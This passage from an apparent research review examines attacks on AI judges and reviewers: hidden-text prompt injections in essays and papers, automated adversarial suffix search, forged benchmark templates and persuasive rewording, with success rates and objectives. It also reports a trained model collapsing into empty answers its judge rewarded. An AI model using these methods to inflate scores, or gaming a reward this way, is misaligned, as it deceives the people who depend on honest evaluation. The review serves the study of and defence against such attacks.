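The winning essay opened with a long string of rare, complicated words. It then contained an instruction to give a score of zero and, in a passage that looked like a computer command, another to give a nine. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that the rare words overloaded the models and made them more susceptible to the instructions. The conflicting instructions seem at least as important, because judges that followed different ones would give nearly opposite scores. Nearly all the effective entries explicitly instructed the judge to print a particular score. Many also used code blocks or unusual formatting to create a boundary in the text, and some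 attributed the command to an authority such as the system.

The contest shows that people can write a text that different judges respond to very differently. It is weaker evidence about students or authors, who want higher scores from every judge and gain nothing from a zero. Entrants also had little reason to worry about a human reader, who would have noticed the winning essay's opening immediately.

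### Success against single judges

Maloyan and Namiot then tested attacks on one judge at a time. They drew 50 items from each of four tasks: answers to general questions, answers to search queries, the MT-Bench chatbot questions, and code reviews. None of these consists of arguments. The simplest of their four attacks was only a command to output the top score. Another imitated the contest winner by putting a string of rare words before the command. The other two were a full three-part injection and an automated search that repeatedly changed the attack based on the judge's output.

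The table gives the percentage of attempts that met their criterion (a change of two points or a changed verdict), averaged over the tasks.

| Judge | Plain command | Rare words, then command | Three-part injection | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | 48.7 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
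| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 |

The rare words made the attack less effective on every judge, by 4 to 13 percentage points. These results don't support Maloyan and Namiot's suggestion that such words overload a model and leave it open to commands. The words may still have helped in the contest, where the goal was disagreement. The three-part structure did better, beating the plain command by about 9 or 10 points on three judges, but it made almost no difference on the smaller Gemma model and did 12 points worse on Llama. The plain command also did slightly better than automated search on Llama, although the paper states that automated search did best on every model.

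Success depended nearly as much on the task as on the model. Averaged over the judges, the plain command succeeded 63% of the time on general questions and 61% on search answers, compared with 43% on MT-Bench and 39% on code reviews. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the gap to preference judgements being more subjective. If they are right, arguments should be among the easier targets, because they rarely have an answer the judge can check.

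An ordinary author would probably succeed less often than the table suggests. Maloyan and Namiot also report separate results for attackers who control only the submitted text and for attackers who can alter the judge's own instructions. Averaged over all judges and tasks, the plain command worked 42.3% of the time for text-only attackers and 58.7% of the time for those who could alter the instructions. The table's plain-command average, 49.3%, lies between the two. The same is true of the other three attacks, so the table appears to pool both kinds of attacker. If so, the paper's best-known figure, 73.8%, partly reflects access that no student or debater would have.

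It is also unclear which tasks that figure covers. The original paper averages it over the four tasks above, but Maloyan's thesis repeats it as a result on MT-Bench and the tasks of the Kaggle contest.

The paper also makes it hard to tell how far the scores moved. It defines "manipulation magnitude" as the absolute score difference, but its results table uses that name for the percentage of attacks that changed the judge's verdict. These percentages are well below the success rates. On the smaller Gemma model, automated search had a success rate of 73.8% but changed the verdict only 35.6% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that this model's output was easy to shift without changing its final decision. An essay writer can't tell from the verdict rates whether a typical successful attack moved the score by two points or eight.

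An attacker learns almost nothing about whether a plain command will work on the real judge by testing it first on an open model. Plain commands that had worked on one open model worked on another 62.6% of the time, but plain commands worked on open models 61.4% of the time overall. Those that had worked on an open model worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 28.7% of the time, compared with 31.1% for plain commands used on those two directly.

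*Superintelligent Judges*, by No More Marking, which runs assessments of school writing, describes how an injection in a pupil's story misled a language model that was comparing it with another story. The organisation expected pupils to try such attacks as soon as they learned that a model was marking them, and concluded that a human had to stay involved. This is one anecdote about an older model. The models in the larger study are also out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, and their developers have since replaced both several times.

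### Hidden text in papers given to AI reviewers

Scientific papers are closer to arguments than chatbot answers are, because a paper has to defend a claim with evidence and reasoning. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on 13 models acting as conference reviewers. They placed the attack text in white, one-point type at the bottom of a paper's last page. They then converted the PDF to text with a standard tool, as an automated reviewing system would, and gave the result to the model. They put the operator's instructions in a separate system message, so the experiment also tested whether the models gave those instructions priority over the paper.

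The models scored each paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, including novelty, technical soundness and ethics. A total of 21 or more out of 35 counted as some form of acceptance, 16 to 20 as borderline and anything lower as rejection. The eight open models reviewed 200 documents, of which 170 were submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 30 were blank conference templates. Human reviewers had rejected 125 of the submissions and accepted 45. The templates contain formatting but no science, so a model that accepts one is not assessing quality. The five proprietary models reviewed only 50 of the documents, to save money.

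Some of the attacks obscured the instruction with misspellings or symbols. Others presented the review as a different task, such as a software test. The rest made false claims of evidence, endorsement or consensus, so they were closer to content attacks than to commands. The table shows how much the share of accepted papers changed under the most and least effective of the 15 attacks on each model.

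| Model | Most effective attack (percentage points) | Least effective attack (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | +86.3 | −11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +81.6 | −8.9 |
| Falcon 3 10B | +66.8 | −33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +47.7 | +2.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | +46.9 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +38.6 | −14.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +37.5 | 0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +35.4 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.0 | 0 |
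| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |

The abstract describes the 86% as a "decision flip rate", while the results give the same number as an increase in the acceptance rate. These can differ. A paper that goes from 19 points to 21 raises the acceptance rate, but it was borderline to begin with, so no rejection has flipped. (The paper calls the figures a "percentage increase". For the proprietary models they mostly move in steps of about two, which is one paper in fifty, so they are evidently percentage points.)

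The attack raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 86 percentage points, so the model must have accepted at most 14% of the papers before the attack and at least 86% afterwards. Human reviewers had accepted fewer than a quarter of them. The average score rose by almost 14 points out of 35, or about two points on each criterion.

One attack raised Qwen 3's acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points, even though no attack raised its average score by more than 2.3 points. This could happen if many papers scored just below the acceptance threshold of 21 without the attack, so that a small increase was enough. Sahoo and colleagues call the model remarkably resilient because of the small change in average score, but it would be much less resilient at a conference that accepts papers by a score threshold.

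Eleven different attacks on Tulu 3 increased acceptance by exactly the same amount, and the average score often rose by about 7.2 points whatever the hidden text contained. Sahoo and colleagues think the model was defaulting to a standard favourable answer rather than following each attack. That seems right, though a weak paper's author benefits just as much either way.

False claims of approval often backfired. A hidden claim that a workshop had unanimously backed the paper lowered Falcon 3's average score by 4.1 points and GPT-5's by about 1. Made-up evidence worked better on some open models, and increased acceptance by 69 percentage points on Gemma 3. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the paper therefore risks hurting its chances. The risk is greatest with Falcon 3. The changes in the table imply that it accepted about a third of the papers without an attack and almost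 none under the attack that backfired most.

Among the proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with about six extra acceptances under one attack and a rise of 2.5 points in its average score. Sahoo and colleagues propose that models trained to follow complicated instructions fall into a "reasoning trap" when an attack looks like a logic puzzle. But GPT-5 also follows complicated instructions well and did not fall into the trap, so this cannot be the whole explanation. No attack produced a net increase in GPT-5 Mini's acceptances, but one raised its average score by 1.8 points. An increase of that size would be harmless at a conference with a fixed acceptance threshold and no papers near it, but it could move a paper up several places in a ranking.

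Sahoo and colleagues also combine these effects into a single vulnerability score for each model. One component is the rise in score as a share of the maximum,

$$\mu_{\text{score}} = \frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{adv}} - S_{\text{orig}})}{35}$$

where $S_{\text{orig}}$ and $S_{\text{adv}}$ are the totals before and after the attack. The other components penalise changed decisions, with the heaviest penalty for a move from rejection straight to acceptance, and take account of what human reviewers had decided. Because the formula counts every fall in score as zero, it measures the harm to the conference better than the attacker's prospects. An attack that raised half the papers by four points and lowered the rest by four would look as though it helped on average.

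An injection can also be written to produce a bad review. *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tests this on 484 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each paper has one clean version and four injected versions, in which white text at the bottom of the first page tells the model to reject the paper and give it a low score. Accepted papers suit this test because their scores have room to fall. The attack is less plausible in practice, since authors can rarely edit a rival's PDF. The paper also states that it does not claim that real conferences leave final decisions to language models.

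### Real manuscripts and conference rules

Authors were already hiding instructions in their papers before most of these experiments appeared. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with hidden text directing AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. According to further details from the report, quoted in the security writer Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, most of the papers were in computer science and the hidden text was one to three sentences long. Some authors asked only for praise, while others dictated which merits the review should mention.

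Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that *Nature* independently found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The number of institutions may be much larger than Nikkei's only because *Nature* counted all the authors, while Nikkei counted lead authors. One of the papers, from December 2024, has white text at the end of the abstract, and another has it in the results section.

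Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that when the news came out, one author planned to withdraw their paper and another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were complying with the rules. Lin regards the practice as a new form of research misconduct. The defence is hard to accept when the instruction asks for praise, because a favourable review looks much the same whether or not a hidden instruction produced it. An author who wanted to catch a reviewer using a chatbot could instead ask for an unusual phrase and look for it in the review.

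ICML made the same distinction in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* in July 2025, which calls hidden text misconduct if it is meant to obtain a favourable review from a language model, but accepts it if it is meant to detect AI use. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models that year, but it did not accept this as an excuse, and compared the offence to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers had found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They left the papers in the programme because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably arranged their travel, but reported the cases to ICML's oversight committee and board.

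These cases show that authors tried to influence reviews with hidden text, but not that it helped their papers. The papers may have deserved acceptance anyway, and perhaps no reviewer gave them to a model.

ICML adopted a much harsher rule for 2026. Its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject every submission by any author of the offending paper, including those who knew nothing about the injection. ICML may also share offenders' names with other conferences and journals that ask for them. Co-authors therefore have a strong reason to check the file for hidden text before submitting it.

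### Conferences that inject their own instructions

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 used injection to catch reviewers who broke the conference's rules on language models. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review is very unlikely to contain both phrases by accident. Someone then checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and commented on it. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

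ICML acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. Of these, 506 had written 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1% of all reviews. They included 398 reciprocal reviewers, authors who review in return for having their own work considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to these reciprocal reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

In 795 cases, hidden text in a PDF reached a model and changed what it wrote, and the change remained in the review that a person submitted. An author's hidden request for a high score would have reached the model the same way. People knew about the hidden text for almost the whole reviewing period and could remove it or rewrite the output, so the true number of AI-written reviews was probably higher.

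NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did something similar in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

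Auer converted a paper to a Word document, saw the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. The organisers have told reviewers who contact them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who doesn't ask could still punish an innocent author. Real attacks also become harder to report if reviewers learn to assume that hidden instructions come from the conference.

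### Resistance of newer models

In one of the few tests of 2026 models, ICML's organisers checked shortly before the submission deadline whether frontier models would follow the hidden instructions. Most did so more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the models, and they add that the result may depend on how a model reads the PDF.

This result is compatible with the near-perfect resistance of GPT-5 in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, because the instructions were very different. Including an odd phrase is harmless and doesn't prevent an honest review, so a model has little reason to refuse. Awarding top marks to a weak paper contradicts what the operator asked for, and developers have strong reason to train models against that. The 80% figure therefore shows that frontier models still read hidden text and often act on it, but it probably overstates how often they would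 raise a score on command.

ICML did not test that, and the judges in the two main experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so there are few measurements of how well the newest models resist hidden instructions when they score or compare arguments. Al Masoud and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026 and selected 45 studies from 863 works, but not all 45 concern attacks on judges. They describe dedicated research on the security of judges as scarce.

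Tests of injection against AI assistants are only a partial substitute for tests against judges. An assistant that sends an email because of a sentence in someone else's message has done something its user never requested, and a safeguard can look for such actions. A judge that gives a 9 because of a hidden instruction has still produced a score, which is the kind of output the operator wanted. To notice the problem, the operator would have to compare that score with the one for the same text without the instruction.

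## Attack phrases found by automated search

Someone who writes an injection by hand has to guess what will change the judge's score. A search algorithm can try adding thousands of different phrases to an argument, measure how each one affects the score and keep the most effective, even if it reads as nonsense or contains no instruction.

### One phrase for every text

In 2024, Raina and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of this kind. They searched for a universal phrase, one that improves the rank of any text it is appended to. Once one person had found such a phrase, anyone else could paste it at the end of their own essay.

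The objective is to find the phrase $\delta$ that minimises the average rank $\bar{r}(\delta)$ of the attacked texts:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \bar{r}(\delta)$$

The averaging makes the phrase universal, because a phrase that lifts one summary and sinks the next gains nothing.

Nobody can try every phrase. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ phrases of four words. Raina and colleagues used a greedy search, which tries every word in first place, keeps the best, then tries every word in second place, and so on. For four words that means only 80,000 candidates. At each step the search picks

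$$\delta_{l+1} = \arg\max_{w \in V}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{s}(x + \delta_{1:l} + w)\big]$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $\delta_{1:l}$ is the phrase so far and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's expected score. The mean score replaces the mean rank because it is cheaper to compute, and a higher score can't worsen a text's rank while its rivals stay the same.

Even with greedy search, scoring 80,000 candidates on 40 summaries each would take 3.2 million calls to the judge. Raina and colleagues therefore ran the search on a surrogate model, FlanT5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. They used 40 machine-written summaries of news articles and 24 replies from conversations, then tested the phrases on articles and conversations that they had not used in the search.

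The phrases that raised absolute scores were mostly strings of rare words of praise. Their position may have helped, because the scoring prompt puts the judged text last, just before the form where the judge fills in its score. Praise at the end of a summary could therefore read as the start of an assessment. Raina and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Large effects on scores, small effects on comparisons

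The table shows the effect of adding four words when FlanT5-XL was the judge. A phrase with no effect would leave the average rank at 8.5 for summaries and 3.5 for dialogue.

| Texts and quality judged | Measure | Clean | With phrase | Average rank with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | Score out of 5 | 3.73 | 4.74 | 1.03 |
| Summaries, consistency | Score out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.35 | 1.71 |
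| Dialogue, overall | Score out of 5 | 2.93 | 4.63 | 1.07 |
| Summaries, overall | Win probability | 50.0% | 51.3% | 7.96 |
| Summaries, consistency | Win probability | 50.0% | 57.1% | 6.32 |
| Dialogue, overall | Win probability | 50.0% | 53.9% | 3.16 |

With absolute scoring, almost any summary that contained the phrase ranked first, partly because scores without the phrase were close together. The average overall scores of the 16 summarising systems ranged only from 3.61 to 3.79, so an increase of a full point was far more than most summaries needed to rank first.

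The 51.3% slightly understates how vulnerable pairwise comparison was. The mean win probability for summaries was 52.8% with one added word, 46.5% with two, 54.5% with three and 51.3% with four. The probability could fall because the algorithm always adds another word, even when every available word makes the phrase worse. An attacker would have done best to stop at three words, but the average rank would still have been 6.97, far from first place.

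FlanT5-XL was a much better judge when it compared summaries than when it scored them, but this probably does not explain most of why scoring was easier to attack. For overall quality, its rankings had a correlation of 0.546 with human rankings under comparison and 0.246 under scoring, and a less accurate judge may be easier to mislead. Raina and colleagues therefore included consistency, where the two correlations were closer (0.471 and 0.377), and scoring was still much easier to attack.

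One of their two other explanations is that an absolute score depends only on the attacked text, so the search just has to find some odd input that the model happens to rate highly. In a comparison, the same phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

The other explanation is that the judge sees each pair in both orders, so the phrase has to make the answer "A" more likely when its text comes first and less likely when it comes second. Raina and colleagues tested this by keeping the attacked summary in one position and running the search again. If the conflict between the two orders were the main obstacle, the attack should have become much stronger, but the best average rank was 6.17 with the attacked summary always first and 7.06 with it always second. Most of the resistance must therefore come from something else. The first explanation may be correct, but they did not test it separately.

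### Transfer to larger models

Raina and colleagues then tried the phrases found using FlanT5-XL on three larger judges. These are the mean overall scores out of 5, with no added words and with four.

| Judge | Summaries, clean | Summaries, with phrase | Dialogue, clean | Dialogue, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL (surrogate) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
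| Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

The phrases worked on Llama-2, did little on Mistral and backfired on GPT-3.5. But the first three words of the dialogue phrase raised GPT-3.5's mean score from 2.57 to 3.61, and adding the fourth erased the gain. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases overfit the surrogate. An attacker who tested only on the surrogate would have added the fourth word, because it raised the surrogate's score.

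Transfer was stronger when the judges rated continuity, meaning how well a reply follows from the conversation. Mistral's mean score rose from 2.01 to 3.27. The result for GPT-3.5 is less certain because the paper prints the same continuity figures for GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XL, and one set must be a copying error. The figures look like GPT-3.5's because every average is a rounded multiple of 1/48. Whole-number scores on the 48 test conversations would produce such averages, and only GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores. If so, adding one word raised its mean score from 3.02 to 4.85.

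According to the abstract, transferred phrases can produce maximum scores regardless of the text. That one-word result comes close to this, but the results for overall quality do not. Overall quality is closer to what someone marking an essay usually wants to know.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker who has the judge's weights can search more efficiently. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the attacker can calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the verdict. The attacker uses the result, called the gradient, to shortlist promising replacements for each token in the added text. The algorithm tries some of them on the judge, keeps the best and repeats. Unlike the greedy word search, it can go back and change an earlier token. Researchers originally developed this method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to make models comply with harmful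 requests.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues, in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced JudgeDeceiver, an attack from 2024 on judges that choose the best of several answers. As Al Masoud and colleagues describe it, the search minimises a weighted sum of three losses, which one can write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{position}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}}$$

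The first loss is low when the judge is likely to choose the attacker's answer. The second is low when the attack works wherever that answer appears in the list. The third is low when a language model assigns the added text a high probability, which makes the attack harder to detect. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third losses count relative to the first. Raina and colleagues had no term like the third, and a check for improbable text caught many of their phrases.

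Maloyan and colleagues compared two simpler objectives. Their first attack goes straight for the verdict. If the judge is choosing between answers A and B, and the attacker wrote B, the search looks for a suffix $\delta$ that maximises

$$P(\text{B} \mid x, a, b \oplus \delta) - P(\text{A} \mid x, a, b \oplus \delta)$$

where $x$ is the question, $a$ and $b$ are the answers, and $\oplus$ means appending.

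The second attack also targets the judge's written justification $j$. It rewards favourable words in the justification, such as "coherent", and penalises unfavourable ones, such as "irrelevant":

$$\sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}} P(t \in j) \;-\; \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}} P(t \in j) \;+\; P(\text{B})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{N}$ are the lists of favourable and unfavourable words, and all probabilities are for the prompt with the suffix included. This objective appeals to an attacker because anyone reading the justification would find reasons that match the verdict. But it only scores words, so "this answer is not coherent" would count in the attacker's favour.

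Both judges had 3 billion parameters, and the texts were answers to MT-Bench questions. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that flipped towards the attacked answer.

| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, targeting the verdict | 31.2 | 32.4 |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Searched, targeting the justification | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Handcrafted request | 5.1 | 5.4 |
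| Searched tokens, shuffled | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random text | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Adding the justification to the objective roughly halved the success rate. This is expected, because the search has to make several things likely at once and only the verdict counts as a success. Maloyan and colleagues do not report how often the justification became more favourable, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would fool someone who reads the judge's reasons.

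The handcrafted attack may be a weak baseline. It flipped about 5% of verdicts, while a plain command succeeded 60% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B in separate experiments by Maloyan and Namiot. The tasks and success criteria differ, but a gap that large suggests that a better-worded handcrafted attack would have come closer to the one found by automated search.

Maloyan and colleagues also say the method needs only the model's output probabilities, but the gradient step they describe needs the weights. The 31% to 32% figure therefore applies to an attacker who has a copy of the judge. They did not test whether the suffixes transferred to any other model.

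Using gradients does not always strengthen an attack. When Raina and colleagues used the same method to refine their four-word phrases, the average rank in the scoring attacks worsened from 1.03 to 2.42 on summaries and from 1.07 to 3.56 on dialogue. The comparison attacks hardly changed.

### A constant answer that won benchmarks

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, combined an automated search with a handmade injection. They entered a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, in three automatic benchmarks for chatbots. The judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

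A null model, which gives the same answer to every question, beat the reference model less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, when its answer simply praised itself or demanded to win. Zheng and colleagues succeeded with an answer that imitated the benchmark's own template. It contains an instruction to ignore the real answers, followed by a fake question and two empty answers. If the judge treats these as the real question and answers, it has nothing to compare and tends to choose the first empty answer. The researchers arranged the labels so that this choice counts as a win for the null model.

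They then searched for a string of tokens to put in front of this answer, making random changes and keeping those that made a win more likely. The search used ten public questions from outside AlpacaEval and took 384 steps. The table compares the results with the best verified entries before October 2024.

| Benchmark | Format | Best verified model | Handmade answer | With searched string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
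| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Pairwise | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Pairwise | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench | Score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length, because judges favour long answers. The null model's answer was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Two of these benchmarks use pairwise comparison, which Raina and colleagues had found hard to attack. The two results are compatible because the phrases in that study had to make the judge prefer one summary over another in a real comparison, whereas the null model's answer replaces the comparison with a fake one.

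The search contributed much less than the handmade part when GPT-4 was the judge, and a searched string on its own did not work. With two Llama 3 models as judges, the search contributed much more than the handmade part. With the smaller model, the handmade answer won 2.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, and adding a searched string raised this to 95.4%. With the larger one, the win rate rose from 0.4% to 95.1%. These searches took 8,192 steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fake template worked less well on the Llama models because they follow instructions less well. If so, better instruction-following makes a judge more vulnerable to this kind of forgery.

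The attack does not depend on the exact wording of the judge's prompt. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on four rewritten versions of the AlpacaEval template, with the smaller Llama model as the judge, and the resulting answer still won 92.1% of the time under the official template. They call their answers transferable because the answers work on unseen questions, but they did not report testing a string found with one judge model on another.

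The attack also works when someone appends it to a genuine answer, which is a more realistic test than a null model. Added to answers from GPT-3.5, it reached win rates above 90% with both Llama judges. A person reading the text would spot it immediately, so the attack is mainly a threat where nobody reads the answers.

In the public GitHub thread *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, xszheng2020 (2024), one of the researchers, asked the AlpacaEval maintainers to put the null model on the leaderboard. A maintainer replied that he would not normally accept such an entry but saw value in telling people about the problem. He accepted it on October 23, 2024, on condition that its name included "(adversarial)" and that the constant answer appeared alongside it. Nobody in the thread mentions changing the template or adding a filter for similar entries. The label tells leaderboard readers that this entry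 is an attack, but labelling does not protect against undeclared attacks.

### Very short answers that judges accept

Training a model against a judge can expose the judge's weaknesses even when no one is looking for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model learned to solve problems and Qwen2.5-72B judged which answers to reward. The training collapsed. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only brief openings, such as a heading that announces a solution, because the judge kept accepting them as correct.

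Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such answers, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges. Each judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the empty response, and had to classify whether the response matched the reference, which it never did. The table shows how often the judges wrongly accepted the response, over five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions.

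| Judge | Average over all answers and question sets | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Individual rates vary a lot around the averages. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on one set of general questions, but accepted it 57.7% of the time on competition mathematics.

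Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. This suggests that the judge had been checking whether the reference answered the question and paying little attention to the response. On one set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors either. It lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

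The result does not carry over directly to arguments. An essay has no reference answer for the judge to check, and a student who submitted only a colon would be caught if anyone looked at the submission. The result matters more to developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts, because training is in effect a long search for whatever the judge rewards. A debating model trained this way might learn a habit that is just as empty but harder to recognise.

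### Transfer to more recent judges

Li and colleagues used their RobustJudge framework to test both handmade attacks and attacks found by search, the latter including the greedy search of Raina and colleagues and the gradient search. They built some of the attacks on one model and used them against another. On machine translation, the attacks found by searching a vocabulary or using a model's internals transferred poorly, and their average quality-adjusted score change was negative for all four judges. Useless additions usually raise that adjusted figure, so the judges probably gave the attacked translations lower scores.

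The strongest attack in that test combined several handmade kinds of injection, with no search, and met the success criterion in 94.6% of attempts at absolute scoring. Among the searched attacks, those that revised the answer using the judge's own feedback did best. Li and colleagues point out that they gave every search a fixed budget, so an attacker who searched longer might do better. This caveat matters because Zheng and colleagues ran thousands of steps to reach 95% on the Llama models.

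Li and colleagues tested attacks on a commercial judge that Alibaba offers on its cloud platform, with access only to its public interface. Standard attacks had little effect, but text optimised by automated search and combined with a long suffix got past the judge's defences and raised its scores. They reported the problem to Alibaba.

None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown how well phrases found by search transfer to them. The older results suggest that an author without access to the judge would do better with a handmade injection than with a phrase found by searching on a surrogate model. If the judge is an open model that the author can download, the phrase doesn't need to transfer, and a long search may succeed almost every time. A search can also avoid strange text, as Yang and colleagues do by searching over ordinary stylistic edits, using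 only the scores the judge returns.

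## Rewording an argument without improving it

Human readers can easily spot an injection and most of the phrases that a search algorithm finds. A rewording attack is harder to spot because it contains no command and reads as ordinary prose. The attacker can also claim, sometimes truthfully, to have been trying to improve the writing.

### Persuasive phrases in wrong answers

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 mathematics questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added a sentence using one of seven persuasion techniques and asked a judge to score the solution's correctness from 0 to 5. They tested 14 judges. Their main table covers four of them (two Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), which gives 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique.

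| Technique | Added sentence | Higher scores (of 24) | Mean change when higher | Mean change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Reminder of the author's effort, in the hope of fair treatment | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | Claim that the judge approved similar work before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | Appeal to the judge's role as a model that values logic | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
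| Authority | Claim that an expert checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praise for the judge's expertise | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claim that most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mention of difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report the mean change only for the combinations in which the score rose. The last column averages all 24 changes, and it shows that claims of majority support and appeals to pity lowered the score on average. These two techniques also add text, so extra length alone can't explain why the others worked.

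The gains are small. A 3.55% rise on a score of 3.5 is about 0.12 points, which could reorder two closely scored texts but would rarely turn a bad mark into a good one. The judges had a bigger problem before anyone tried to persuade them, as they gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. (Some of those solutions may have deserved partial credit.)

The paper concludes that all the judges are vulnerable, but GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. GPT-4o's rank among the 14 judges is unclear because the paper calls it the most robust in one place and more susceptible than GPT-4o mini in another. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave higher scores more often than the 8B version.

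The three most reliable techniques all involve addressing the judge about the judging, which would look odd in an essay that a teacher might read. Appeals to experts or popular opinion fit much more naturally into an ordinary argument, but they worked less often.

Combining techniques had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency alone raised scores by an average of 2.4% over the six benchmarks, and identity alone by 1.5%. Together they raised scores by 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Hwang and colleagues list only the ten best of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair would raise scores by less.

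The same judge also compared two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders, with the persuasive sentence in solution A only. The consistency technique raised A's win rate from 36% to 42%, while B's went from 41% to 40.5% and ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. If a tie counts as half a win, A's share rose from 47.5% to just under 51%. A also won more often with four of the other techniques and slightly less often with pity. The paper reports that six of seven techniques succeeded, but its table leaves out flattery. These results fit the small effects that Raina and colleagues measured when they attacked pairwise comparisons with phrases found by search.

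### Paraphrasing guided by the score

A search guided by the judge's scores can also work in ordinary prose. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (January 2026), Kaneko demonstrated this on scientific papers, changing only the abstract.

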